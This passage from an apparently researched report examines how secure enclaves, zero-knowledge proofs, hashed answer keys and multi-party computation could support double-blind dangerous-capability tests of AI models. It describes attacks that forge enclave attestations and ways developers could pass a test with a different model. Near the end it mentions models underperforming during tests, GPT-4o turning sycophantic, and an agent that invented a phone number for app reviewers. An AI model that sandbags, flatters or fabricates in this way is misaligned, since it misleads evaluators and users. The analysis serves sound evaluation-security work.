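The 2026 pilots ran on an NVIDIA H100 and TDX, the Intel technology that TEE.fail broke. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked the pilots, but Google had physical control of the machine, so the evaluators were trusting Google not to attack it.

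Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no fix, as did AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) a month earlier in response to Battering RAM.

This is consistent with what both companies had already published. They designed server enclaves for data centres, where the operator handles physical security. However, many customers, including the organisations in a double-blind test, use enclaves because they do not want to rely on the operator.

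Existing machines will probably stay vulnerable because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. Intel's earlier enclaves encrypted memory more strongly but could protect only 512 megabytes, far too little for a large AI model.

AMD has sometimes fixed vulnerabilities outside its stated limits. In December 2025, it released firmware fixes for a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope. The attack, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, could let someone run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD's limits may therefore partly reflect what an update can repair.

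Some users of enclaves now check where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that accept only hardware in a known cloud, or only specific processors known to be in a secure place. These checks make it harder to impersonate an enclave, but users must again trust whoever guards the building.

### Attacks through the host's own software

A dishonest host may be able to compromise an enclave without physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reports on one such attack, Fabricked, which researchers described in a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. It let a malicious cloud host read and write memory protected by AMD's enclaves and forge attestation reports, and it worked every time.

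AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes the flaw more mildly, as a possible loss of integrity on some recent processors, and gives it a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The score is lower because an attacker needs administrator rights on the host machine. That requirement offers little protection in a double-blind test, where whoever runs the host has those rights and may be the party that must not see the data. AMD's fix is a firmware update.

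Other faults have followed the same pattern. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that could let a malicious hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, interfere with a program inside an enclave. In February, AMD (2026) listed several more. It scored one at 8.7 because a privileged attacker could switch on a debugging interface in the chip and possibly expose confidential data. AMD issued fixes for these too, so both sides can protect themselves from known flaws by refusing machines with outdated firmware, but this does not protect them from a flaw that only the attacker knows.

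Some users deal with this risk by trusting their cloud provider after all. A timing attack on Intel's TDX came to light in October 2025, and it prompted a response from Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain. Its *T-time attack analysis* concluded that the attack did not directly affect its products, because Flashbots rented machines from providers it trusted not to misuse their control. This is reasonable for a company that can choose its host, but it does not help much when the evaluator's host is the developer.

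### What outsiders know about NVIDIA's GPUs

Outsiders know less about how GPUs protect data than about how Intel's and AMD's processors do. NVIDIA has published few detailed specifications and keeps most of the relevant firmware closed, so in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the H100's design from experiments, patents and the open parts of NVIDIA's software. They could not establish which of two internal processors produces the attestation, because a conference talk named one and NVIDIA's patents name the other. This shows how little an outside reviewer can check, though the researchers point out that it makes no difference to security, since users have to trust both processors.

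The GPU is also exposed to weaknesses in the processor beside it, because its protected mode works only with an Intel or AMD enclave, which holds the secret data first and controls the GPU's settings. According to Gu and colleagues, anyone who breaks into that enclave has effectively broken the GPU's protection as well. The researchers reported all their security findings to NVIDIA.

An enclave encrypts the computer's main memory, but an H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory, so the weights and the questions sit there in readable form while the test runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the direct links between several H100s are also unencrypted, so the data has to take a slower route through the main processor. The GPU's memory is sealed into the same package as its processor, and Gu and colleagues say that tapping it would be difficult and could easily ruin the chip.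 However, they list such attacks among those that NVIDIA's protection does not cover.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This matters for frontier models, which are too big for a single GPU.

### The faults in WhatsApp's private AI

An enclave with sound hardware can still fail if the software around it has faults. WhatsApp encrypts its users' messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but an AI model cannot summarise a conversation without readable text. Meta therefore built a system that processes messages inside AMD and NVIDIA enclaves. Like Google in the 2026 pilots, Meta runs the service but must not see the data.

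The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues. Eight were of high severity and could have let an attacker get around the privacy protections. Several of the faults would matter just as much in a double-blind test:

- The system loaded some settings after it had taken the fingerprint of its software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run extra code, for example to record every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid.
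- The fingerprint also left out the tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present. A malicious host could have supplied false ones to gain access to protected memory.
- WhatsApp accepted the firmware's own claim about which security updates it had.
- The attestation contained nothing to show that it was new. Someone who had broken into an enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely and collected messages on a computer of their own.

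Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all minor, and gave its reasons for each. The system now restricts what the settings can contain and checks the hardware tables at startup. It also reads the update level from AMD's signed certificate and ties each attestation to a single connection.

The fault with the updates occurred even though AMD's certificate contained the correct firmware version. In their report on the 2026 pilots, Trask and colleagues write that a machine cannot misreport its firmware version, because the version is bound into the key that signs the attestation. That is true only if the software that verifies the attestation checks the signed version, and WhatsApp's did not. Trask and colleagues' procedure also calls for a new random number in every attestation, but a written procedure does not show that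 the finished software follows it. Trail of Bits thought that Meta could have caught many of the issues by testing what happened when components misbehaved.

The auditors concluded that enclaves can make private AI possible. They blamed the faults on how Meta had built and deployed its system, not on enclaves themselves, and expected other systems to have the same faults. The report on the 2026 pilots mentions no comparable audit of the complete system, and an official considering an enclave for hazard data should ask for one.

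### When the opponent is a state

A company that rents an enclave usually worries about criminals, careless administrators and perhaps a dishonest employee at the cloud provider. A government with classified questions also has to consider foreign intelligence services, which can recruit a technician, intercept equipment before delivery or keep an undisclosed software flaw in reserve for years. KU Leuven's researchers also considered this kind of opponent, giving maintenance staff and the large-scale government surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed as examples of how someone might reach a server's motherboard.

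An intelligence service could have paid the $170,000 estimated earlier, so the fall in price matters less to a government than to a company. A government has more reason to worry that the attack worked on fully updated machines and that the chip makers do not intend to stop it.

Keeping the machine in a guarded government building would remove much of this threat, because cloud staff and foreign agents would find it much harder to reach the hardware. Both sides would also know which machine they were using, which would make them less likely to accept a forged report from another machine.

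Custody mainly protects whoever has it. If the government kept the machine, its technicians would have the access that the 2025 attacks required, and the developer would have to trust them with its weights. The government would have to trust the developer with its questions if the developer kept the machine instead. Warhead hosts and inspectors had a similar argument over who could touch the equipment last, and they never fully settled it. Custody also doesn't protect against flaws like Fabricked, which an administrator can exploit without opening the case.

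Even so, an enclave in a government building is safer for the developer than an ordinary copy of the model on a government computer. An administrator can take an ordinary copy with a single command, whereas taking the weights from an enclave requires a deliberate attack and some skill. An enclave in the developer's cloud similarly protects the evaluator's questions, which would otherwise arrive in plain text. This protection may be enough for confidential benchmarks. It is harder to justify relying on it for classified weapons questions, because one successful attack does permanent damage.

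### A warning about the mathematics

Attestation depends on mathematics as well as hardware. Someone who could forge a chip maker's digital signature could fake an attestation without stealing a key from a chip.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had independently revealed flaws in some of the algorithms that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect everyone who uses those algorithms. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

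Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Until someone names the algorithms, developers and evaluators cannot tell whether chip makers use any of them to sign attestations. If chip makers do, machines already in use may be hard to repair. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA burns each GPU's identity key into the chip during manufacture, and nobody can change it afterwards.

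The encryption that protects files on their way to the enclave has to stay secure for longer than the signature on the attestation. A forged attestation is useful only if the attacker has it in time for the test. But someone who records the encrypted questions can store them until they can be decrypted, and a weapons question may still be dangerous decades later.

Newer algorithms can have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, though the attack did not affect any system in use. Otto therefore suggests judging organisations by how easily they can replace an algorithm, not by how much they trust a particular one. Keys fixed in hardware are a drawback by that standard.

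### Proofs written by AI

AI may also make some of the trusted software easier to check. A formal proof can show that a program behaves properly on every input within stated limits, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), but a computer can check them. The proofs apply to compiled code, which suits enclaves because an attestation identifies the compiled file. A proof about the source code would not rule out a fault introduced by the compiler.

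The properties proved are still narrow. Some of the proofs show that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The enclave trials used Intel and AMD processors, which run different compiled code. An evaluator also needs the stronger guarantee that nothing except the agreed result leaves the enclave.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a checked proof covers only its own model of a program and its own statement of what the program should do. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of checking, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts. But the WhatsApp audit supports their point. A proof that the fingerprinted program kept messages private could have been correct and still missed the settings the system loaded afterwards, unless its model of the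 program included them.

Outsiders also cannot prove much about firmware they are not allowed to read. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA could commission proofs about their own firmware and publish exactly what those proofs covered.

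## Replacing trusted hardware with cryptographic proof

A developer can now prove mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer, so an evaluator can check this without trusting the chip maker or the machine's owner. In 2024 such proofs were practical only for fairly small models, but by November 2026 Anthropic had produced them for a model with 400 billion parameters. The proofs keep the developer's weights secret but do not hide the test questions from the developer. Other cryptographic methods could in principle hide both, but they are much further from practical use.

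### What a proof about a model shows

The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, $W$. It then runs the model on a question, $x$, and releases the output, $y$, with a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy

$$y = F(W, x),$$

where $F$ is the agreed calculation. The evaluator learns only that the committed model can produce this output. A proof can also cover the grading, in which case it can establish a score without revealing the answers. The physical warhead protocol can only compare two objects, whereas a digital proof can cover any calculation that somebody can write as equations.

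Writing those equations is most of the work. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, give the example of finding the larger of two numbers. To prove that $c$ is the larger of $a$ and $b$, the developer shows that

$$(c-a)(c-b) = 0, \qquad c-a \geq 0, \qquad c-b \geq 0.$$

The equation means that $c$ equals one of the numbers, and the inequalities mean that neither is larger than $c$.

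A language model needs billions of such conditions. Checking them one by one would be slow and expose the weights, so the developer encodes the numbers as polynomials and commits to them, and the evaluator checks the polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the random point is chosen from $p$ possible values, a false polynomial passes with probability at most $d/p$, which is negligible when $p$ is large enough. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the checked values reveal nothing about the real ones.

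### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, designed a way to check what developers say about their private models. It has four steps:

1. The developer converts its model into a circuit, the full list of conditions that the calculation must satisfy. This produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
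2. The developer runs the model on a set of test questions in the ordinary way and records the outputs.
3. It makes a proof for each output and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights.
4. A customer who later doubts that they are using the tested model can challenge the developer to prove that one of its outputs came from weights with the same hash.

Publishing the proofs in this form reveals the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. South and colleagues therefore describe an additional proof that checks the others, grades the answers and releases only the score. The extra proof takes more computation, and somebody has to audit the grading code.

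In the fourth step, the developer makes the proof after the customer has received the answer, so it shows only that the tested model could have given that answer. A different model may have given it.

The scheme was far too slow for a real language model. The published tests included only one transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, and it had 250,000 parameters. Each proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to make, required a 219-gigabyte key, and covered only one token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. A 20-token answer would have taken more than 15 hours unless the developer made the proofs in parallel. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

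### Proving how a model was trained

Waiwitlikhit's team extended the idea to training with a system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example and uses public random numbers to set the training order, because a developer who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour. The developer then proves each training step and commits to the final weights. An auditor can then send a program that computes something about the data or the model, and the developer runs it and returns the result with a proof.

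The tests used small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds for one image model, depending on numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The costs of the audits varied widely:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Whether the recommender ranked a film unfairly low | $0.42 to $10.59 |
| Whether a set of 1,020 flower pictures contained copyrighted images | $108 |
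| How the recommender would have behaved if trained differently | $8,456 |

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect training data that somebody has deliberately corrupted.

Training remains much harder to prove than a single answer, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The largest model in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a more recent system for proving training, had 13 billion parameters, and proving the operations that the system covers took 130.6 seconds for a 512-token sample. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so a developer could probably prove only small samples of a full training run.

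### From thousands of parameters to billions

Proofs of individual answers have improved much faster. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. In 2025 Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, cut the time for the much smaller GPT-2 to about 22 seconds. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) addressed the far larger DeepSeek-V3 but measured only some of its components. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive".

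Two systems overturned that judgement in November. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. It also described FlashProve, a system that Anthropic had developed at the same time. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

| System | Model size | Proving time | Weights hidden? |
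|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 s per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 803 s | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The FlashProve time follows from its reported speed of about 111 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100. By default, each proof covers one token, the model's most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. One token is enough to answer a multiple-choice question, so proving the answers to 1,000 such questions would take one H100 about two and a half hours. One-token proofs are much less suitable for tests in which a model reasons at length or works through a task as an agent.

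Producing a proof still costs far more than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as an efficient commercial system takes to process the same text. For Sable the ratio is 41 to 50, at a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. These costs would be a burden on every customer request but are small for an official test of a few thousand questions.

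Sable is not yet suitable for a secret model, because each of its proofs reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would expose them completely.

### What a proof can miss

The proofs from FlashProve and Sable cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, not the version customers normally use. They make this substitution because AI models normally calculate with fractions, and the rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. Sable's version of its 32-billion-parameter model chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

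These differences may matter less for a test score. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. An evaluator could tolerate a gap of that size for most purposes, but not when a model's score is close to a pass mark.

Song's system avoids the substitution by checking random samples of the model's ordinary calculation and allowing for normal rounding. It has produced complete proofs only for much smaller models. The proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

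Checking samples can also miss cheating. At the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch companies that save money by secretly serving a cheaper model, which would change most of the calculation. A developer that wants its model to look harmless may need to change only a few words in each answer. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

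FlashProve has a similar weakness. According to Solberg, if a company cuts a reply short, the system accepts it as a valid shorter reply. This might only annoy a customer, but in a capability test the missing part could contain the dangerous answer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. The developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals a small part of it. That part includes some of the model's weights, so the method is fast partly because it gives up some secrecy.

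A proof can also be valid when the developer has committed to the wrong model. For example, proofs would be valid for the "hollow" models described in research that Song cites, in which most of the weights do nothing useful although the architecture looks large.

### Why the developer still sees the questions

None of these systems provides mutual privacy. In South and colleagues' scheme, the question is a public input to the proof, and in ZkAudit, the auditor sends the test program to the developer. These are the two auditing proposals that Bucknall and colleagues criticised. FlashProve and Sable have the same limitation because whoever produces the proof must run the model, which requires both the weights and the question in readable form.

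South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks whose questions would be hidden from the public but not from the developer. The developer could publish a hash of the test set and prove its score without releasing the questions. They concede that such a score would be "information-free in a vacuum", since outsiders would not know what the test measured. They suggest that a company or regulator could run a trusted private benchmark, but do not explain how the developer could run the model without seeing the questions.

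Bucknall and colleagues hoped that future cryptography could at least guarantee that a developer was not logging an evaluator's questions, but they knew of no work that did this. For now, a government could use these proofs to test a model with unclassified questions, or to check that a public model has the same weights as one it tested earlier.

### Publishing questions with scrambled answers

Another approach lets the developer see the questions and hides only the answer key. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a hash of each correct answer. The developer can then hash its model's reply and check whether the two hashes match, much as a website checks a password without storing it. If they don't match, the developer learns that the reply is wrong but not what the correct answer is.

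The test's organiser does not need to see the answers either. Several experts each write questions and hash their own answers, adding the question to each answer before hashing so that nobody can prepare a table of hashed common answers in advance. The organiser sends the questions to the other experts, who return hashes of their answers. The organiser discards questions that too few experts answered or whose hashes do not match, and publishes the rest.

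The method suits questions with one precise but obscure answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. A correct answer in slightly different words would not match the hash, so the method does not work for essays, experimental plans or anything else that takes judgement to grade. Yes-or-no questions are also unsuitable because anyone could hash both answers and see which one matched.

To slow down guessing, Bricman suggests a hash that takes about a minute to compute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying 10,000 possible answers would then take about a week on one core, or ten minutes on a thousand cores. Bricman acknowledges that an attacker could also use an AI model to put the most likely answers first, and says the aim is to make guessing unattractive rather than impossible.

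He acknowledges other weaknesses. A developer could lie about its score, and the method cannot detect a model that hides its knowledge. The questions remain in plain text, so they could draw attention to dangerous subjects, and hiding the answers might make people more curious.

Bricman's remedy, mixing the sensitive questions with less important ones, makes the score less informative. If only a tenth of the questions were sensitive, a model could score 90% and miss all of them, or score 10% by getting only those right. Hashmarks seems most useful where the questions are safe to publish and only the answers are dangerous, which excludes classified questions.

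In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to guard against false claims of success. They publish the problems, and developers prove that their models' answers are correct without revealing the answers. The tests used two kinds of mathematical problem whose answers a computer can check with a formula. Few questions about weapons can be checked this way. A developer that wanted a low score could also submit fewer proofs.

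### Calculating without seeing the data

To hide both the questions and the weights, one side must be able to run the model on data it cannot read. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The evaluator could encrypt its questions and send them to the developer, which would run the model and return encrypted answers that only the evaluator could decrypt. The weights would never leave the developer.

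Secure multi-party computation instead splits each secret into random-looking pieces. Suppose two sides want to add their secret numbers, 42 and 30, on a counter that returns to 0 after 99. The first side splits 42 into 90 and 52, which add up to 142 and so show as 42. The second splits 30 into 85 and 45. Each side keeps one piece of its own number and gives the other piece away:

| | First side | Second side |
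|---|---|---|
| Piece of 42 | 90 | 52 |
| Piece of 30 | 85 | 45 |
| Total on the counter | 75 | 97 |

The two totals add up to 172, which shows as 72, the correct sum. A single piece reveals nothing about the other side's number. But either side could work out the other's number by subtracting its own from 72, so the parties have to choose an output that reveals little.

Each side can add its pieces alone, but the two sides must exchange messages to multiply secret numbers, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. Researchers have applied both methods to language models since 2022. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that both add significant overhead, and that much of the overhead in multi-party computation comes from communication.

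Waiwitlikhit's team estimated that training an eight-layer image classifier could require up to 5 petabytes of that communication and $450,000 in network charges if the system had to withstand cheating. For another small image model, they put the network charges at $475,234 even if everyone followed the rules, compared with $2,417 for making zero-knowledge proofs of the training. These figures are not estimates for a test, since answering a question takes far less computation than training, but they show that moving data can cost more than the calculation itself.

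The evaluator would also need evidence that the developer had used the right model. As South and colleagues point out, these methods keep inputs private but do not give outsiders proof that the calculation was correct. Adding a zero-knowledge proof would itself require a lot of computation.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What the parties must trust | Hidden from the developer | Hidden from the evaluator | Cost | Largest test |
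|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Nothing | Weights, but not architecture | 71 to 93 times ordinary processing for FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters |
| Hashmarks | The developer's honesty about its score | Correct answers that nobody has guessed | The model | About a minute of computing per answer | None; a proposal only |
| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics, and the developer to use the right model | Questions and answers | Weights | Significant overhead | Language models |
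| Multi-party computation | Both sides to follow the rules, unless they pay for stronger protection | Questions | Weights | Significant overhead, much of it communication | Language models |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the machine's host and the attestation service | Questions | Weights | 5–7% slower in ordinary use | About 744 billion parameters, with public weights |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that must rely on cryptography alone and leave evidence that others can check later. It recommends enclaves instead when people are willing to trust the hardware. A dangerous capability test is an occasional audit, so the proofs would suit it well if the questions were not secret. When the questions are secret, only enclaves have so far protected both sides with modest overhead on large models.

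Cryptographic proofs also depend on things that most evaluators cannot check themselves. The scheme by South and colleagues needs public random numbers that many volunteers generate together, and it is secure only if at least one volunteer destroyed their secret contribution. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions and do not need this step, but they still need correct software. Anthropic proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. According to Solberg, the code that runs the protocol has been tested but not proved correct.

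## Judging the result of a double-blind test

A double-blind test can keep both sides' secrets and still give a misleading score. The developer may have supplied a version of its model that no customer will use, or the evaluator's questions may have failed to reveal what the model can do. People usually catch such mistakes by examining the model, the questions and the answers, but a double-blind test limits who can see them. So whoever receives the score needs other evidence, and the two sides have to arrange most of it before the test begins.

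### The tested version and the released one

Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have a reason to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. Customers want a capable model, but one that looks harmless does better in a dangerous capability test.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, some Volkswagen cars contained software that detected official tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When it detected no test, it made the emission controls less effective.

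Volkswagen might not have managed this without knowing the test procedure in such detail, and hiding the questions keeps similar knowledge from an AI developer. But Volkswagen needed the software because other people had its cars. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the model, so it could cheat by handing over a different file even if the questions are secret.

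The version tested and the version on sale can also differ without any deception by the developer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much in that time that the results no longer apply to the version on sale.

After the launch, the model's public name doesn't reliably identify the version customers are using. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with its users, and the company reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* to argue that a safety finding has little value if nobody can tell which system it describes.

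They also examined a code that OpenAI attached to some replies to identify the set-up that had produced them. For two months they sent the same prompt to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. The most consistent was a dated version of GPT-4o. Dated versions are supposed to stay fixed, but this one returned 37 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of replies. The least consistent model name returned 223. OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes cover, so this variation does not show that the weights changed, but it does mean that an outsider could not use the codes to check.

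A developer could give better evidence by running the released model in an enclave too. Each reply would then carry a signature tied to particular weights and settings, so any change to them would show. Ristea and Mavroudis consider cost the main obstacle. They also warn that this would not stop a developer that controlled the whole attestation system.

Outsiders can instead try to recognise a model by its behaviour, without the developer's help. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the checker first puts a set of prompts to a copy it trusts and records how often each one-token answer appears. It then puts the same prompts to the service it wants to check. The score is the average difference between the two sets of answers,

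$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\hat p_j^{\,\text{ref}} \,\|\, \hat p_j^{\,E}\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of prompts and JSD is a standard measure that equals zero when two distributions are identical. If $s$ is below an agreed limit, the checker accepts that the models are the same.

This kind of check works best against carelessness. A developer that can recognise the checker's prompts can tune a different model to give the expected answers. An honest developer can also fail, because most such tests compare a service with a single reference set-up. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that an ordinary change to that set-up can then look like a substitution. The checker also needs a reference it already trusts, as a warhead inspector does.

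Even a good match eventually goes out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which deals with fairness audits, recommends a new audit whenever a developer retires a version, redirects customers to another one or changes its fingerprint. That would be impractical for a classified test if the fingerprint changed as often as OpenAI's codes did. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) offer a more workable rule, that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. Automated systems would monitor for small changes, and people would do a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

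### Testing without the safeguards

Testing the worst a model could do often requires a version that does not refuse requests, which makes it harder to check that the tested model is the released one. If the developer's safeguards are separate filters on prompts and replies, it can switch them off for the test without changing the weights, so the tested file's hash should match the released file's. If the developer trained the model itself to refuse, the two versions have different weights, so their hashes will differ even if the developer is honest. The hash still identifies the tested file, but it cannot show how closely that file is related to the released model.

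Bucknall and colleagues recommend giving the evaluator access to versions with and without safeguards, which lets the evaluator measure how effective the safeguards are. Developers who sign the EU code commit to providing versions without safeguards "where appropriate", but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what sufficient access means in practice.

Readers of a result need to know which safeguards were active. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks for this and the exact model version. Some developers have published only results obtained with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them.

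### Long tasks, tools and second attempts

Fixed questions suit a double-blind test because a program can ask them and mark short answers with nobody watching. But *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores on fixed tests can be too high or too low. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar tasks, without giving it the wider ability the test is meant to measure. A model can also fail for a trivial reason, such as a website's check that its visitor is human.

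Kapoor and colleagues suggest adding a few long tasks in real settings, where people help the model past irrelevant obstacles and read the full record of the run afterwards. In their first trial, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one intervention that could have been avoided, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The record showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

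Such a trial would be hard to run double-blind because the agent needs the internet, while an enclave's software is meant to send out little or nothing. The people watching would also see any hazard data in the task.

Evaluators can avoid one common error by giving the model enough time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from Britain's AI Security Institute, let models work for much longer than usual and submit repeated answers. They measured the time in tokens, and the gains varied widely:

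| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit, in tokens | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The cybersecurity results are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so even that large budget was too small to show the most they could do. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a short test may understate their abilities more than it did those of older models.

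On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9.3 points without feedback on whether the model's answers were right, and 25.2 points with it. An evaluator has to decide which case is closer to real misuse. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, but a person following written advice may not find out until much later.

The software around a model can change its score just as much. It controls, for example, whether the model plans before it acts and whether it reviews its own work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three such programs on the same general research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst programs. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. One of the programs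 also had different web tools, so the way it organised the work may not explain the whole difference. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

### Adapting a test without seeing the answers

Evaluators normally deal with these problems by trial and error. They read the first answers, notice that the model has misunderstood the format or run out of time, and change the prompt or the tools. Starace says METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time on this for two models in one of its studies. An evaluator that receives only a total score cannot do this, so it cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that every answer arrived in the wrong format.

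The evaluator could practice on another model, but Starace's results suggest that what it learns may not apply to the model being tested. On the harder tasks, a program that divided the work among a planner, a worker and a reviewer beat the simplest program for the Claude models but not for the models from Google and OpenAI. The most capable Claude model also gained the most from the more structured programs on those tasks, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the choice of program.

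Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. Starace cites a study of 33 such programs in which the models' ranking stayed stable while their absolute scores became hard to predict. A blind test may therefore show fairly reliably that a new model is more capable than the last one, if both were tested under the same conditions. It is weaker evidence that a model falls below a fixed danger threshold.

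Models may also perform below their ability during a test. Charnock and colleagues say that reading a model's reasoning can help an evaluator tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on its ability. But if the questions are classified, that reasoning may be as sensitive as the answers.

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model but learn little else about it. The evaluators in the 2026 enclave pilots could do little more. Charnock and colleagues consider the lowest level suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. The highest level adds access to the model's internals and is meant for cases such as a sudden jump in ability or a launch that depends on the result. A government would also be most likely to want a classified test in those cases.

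### Who grades hazardous answers

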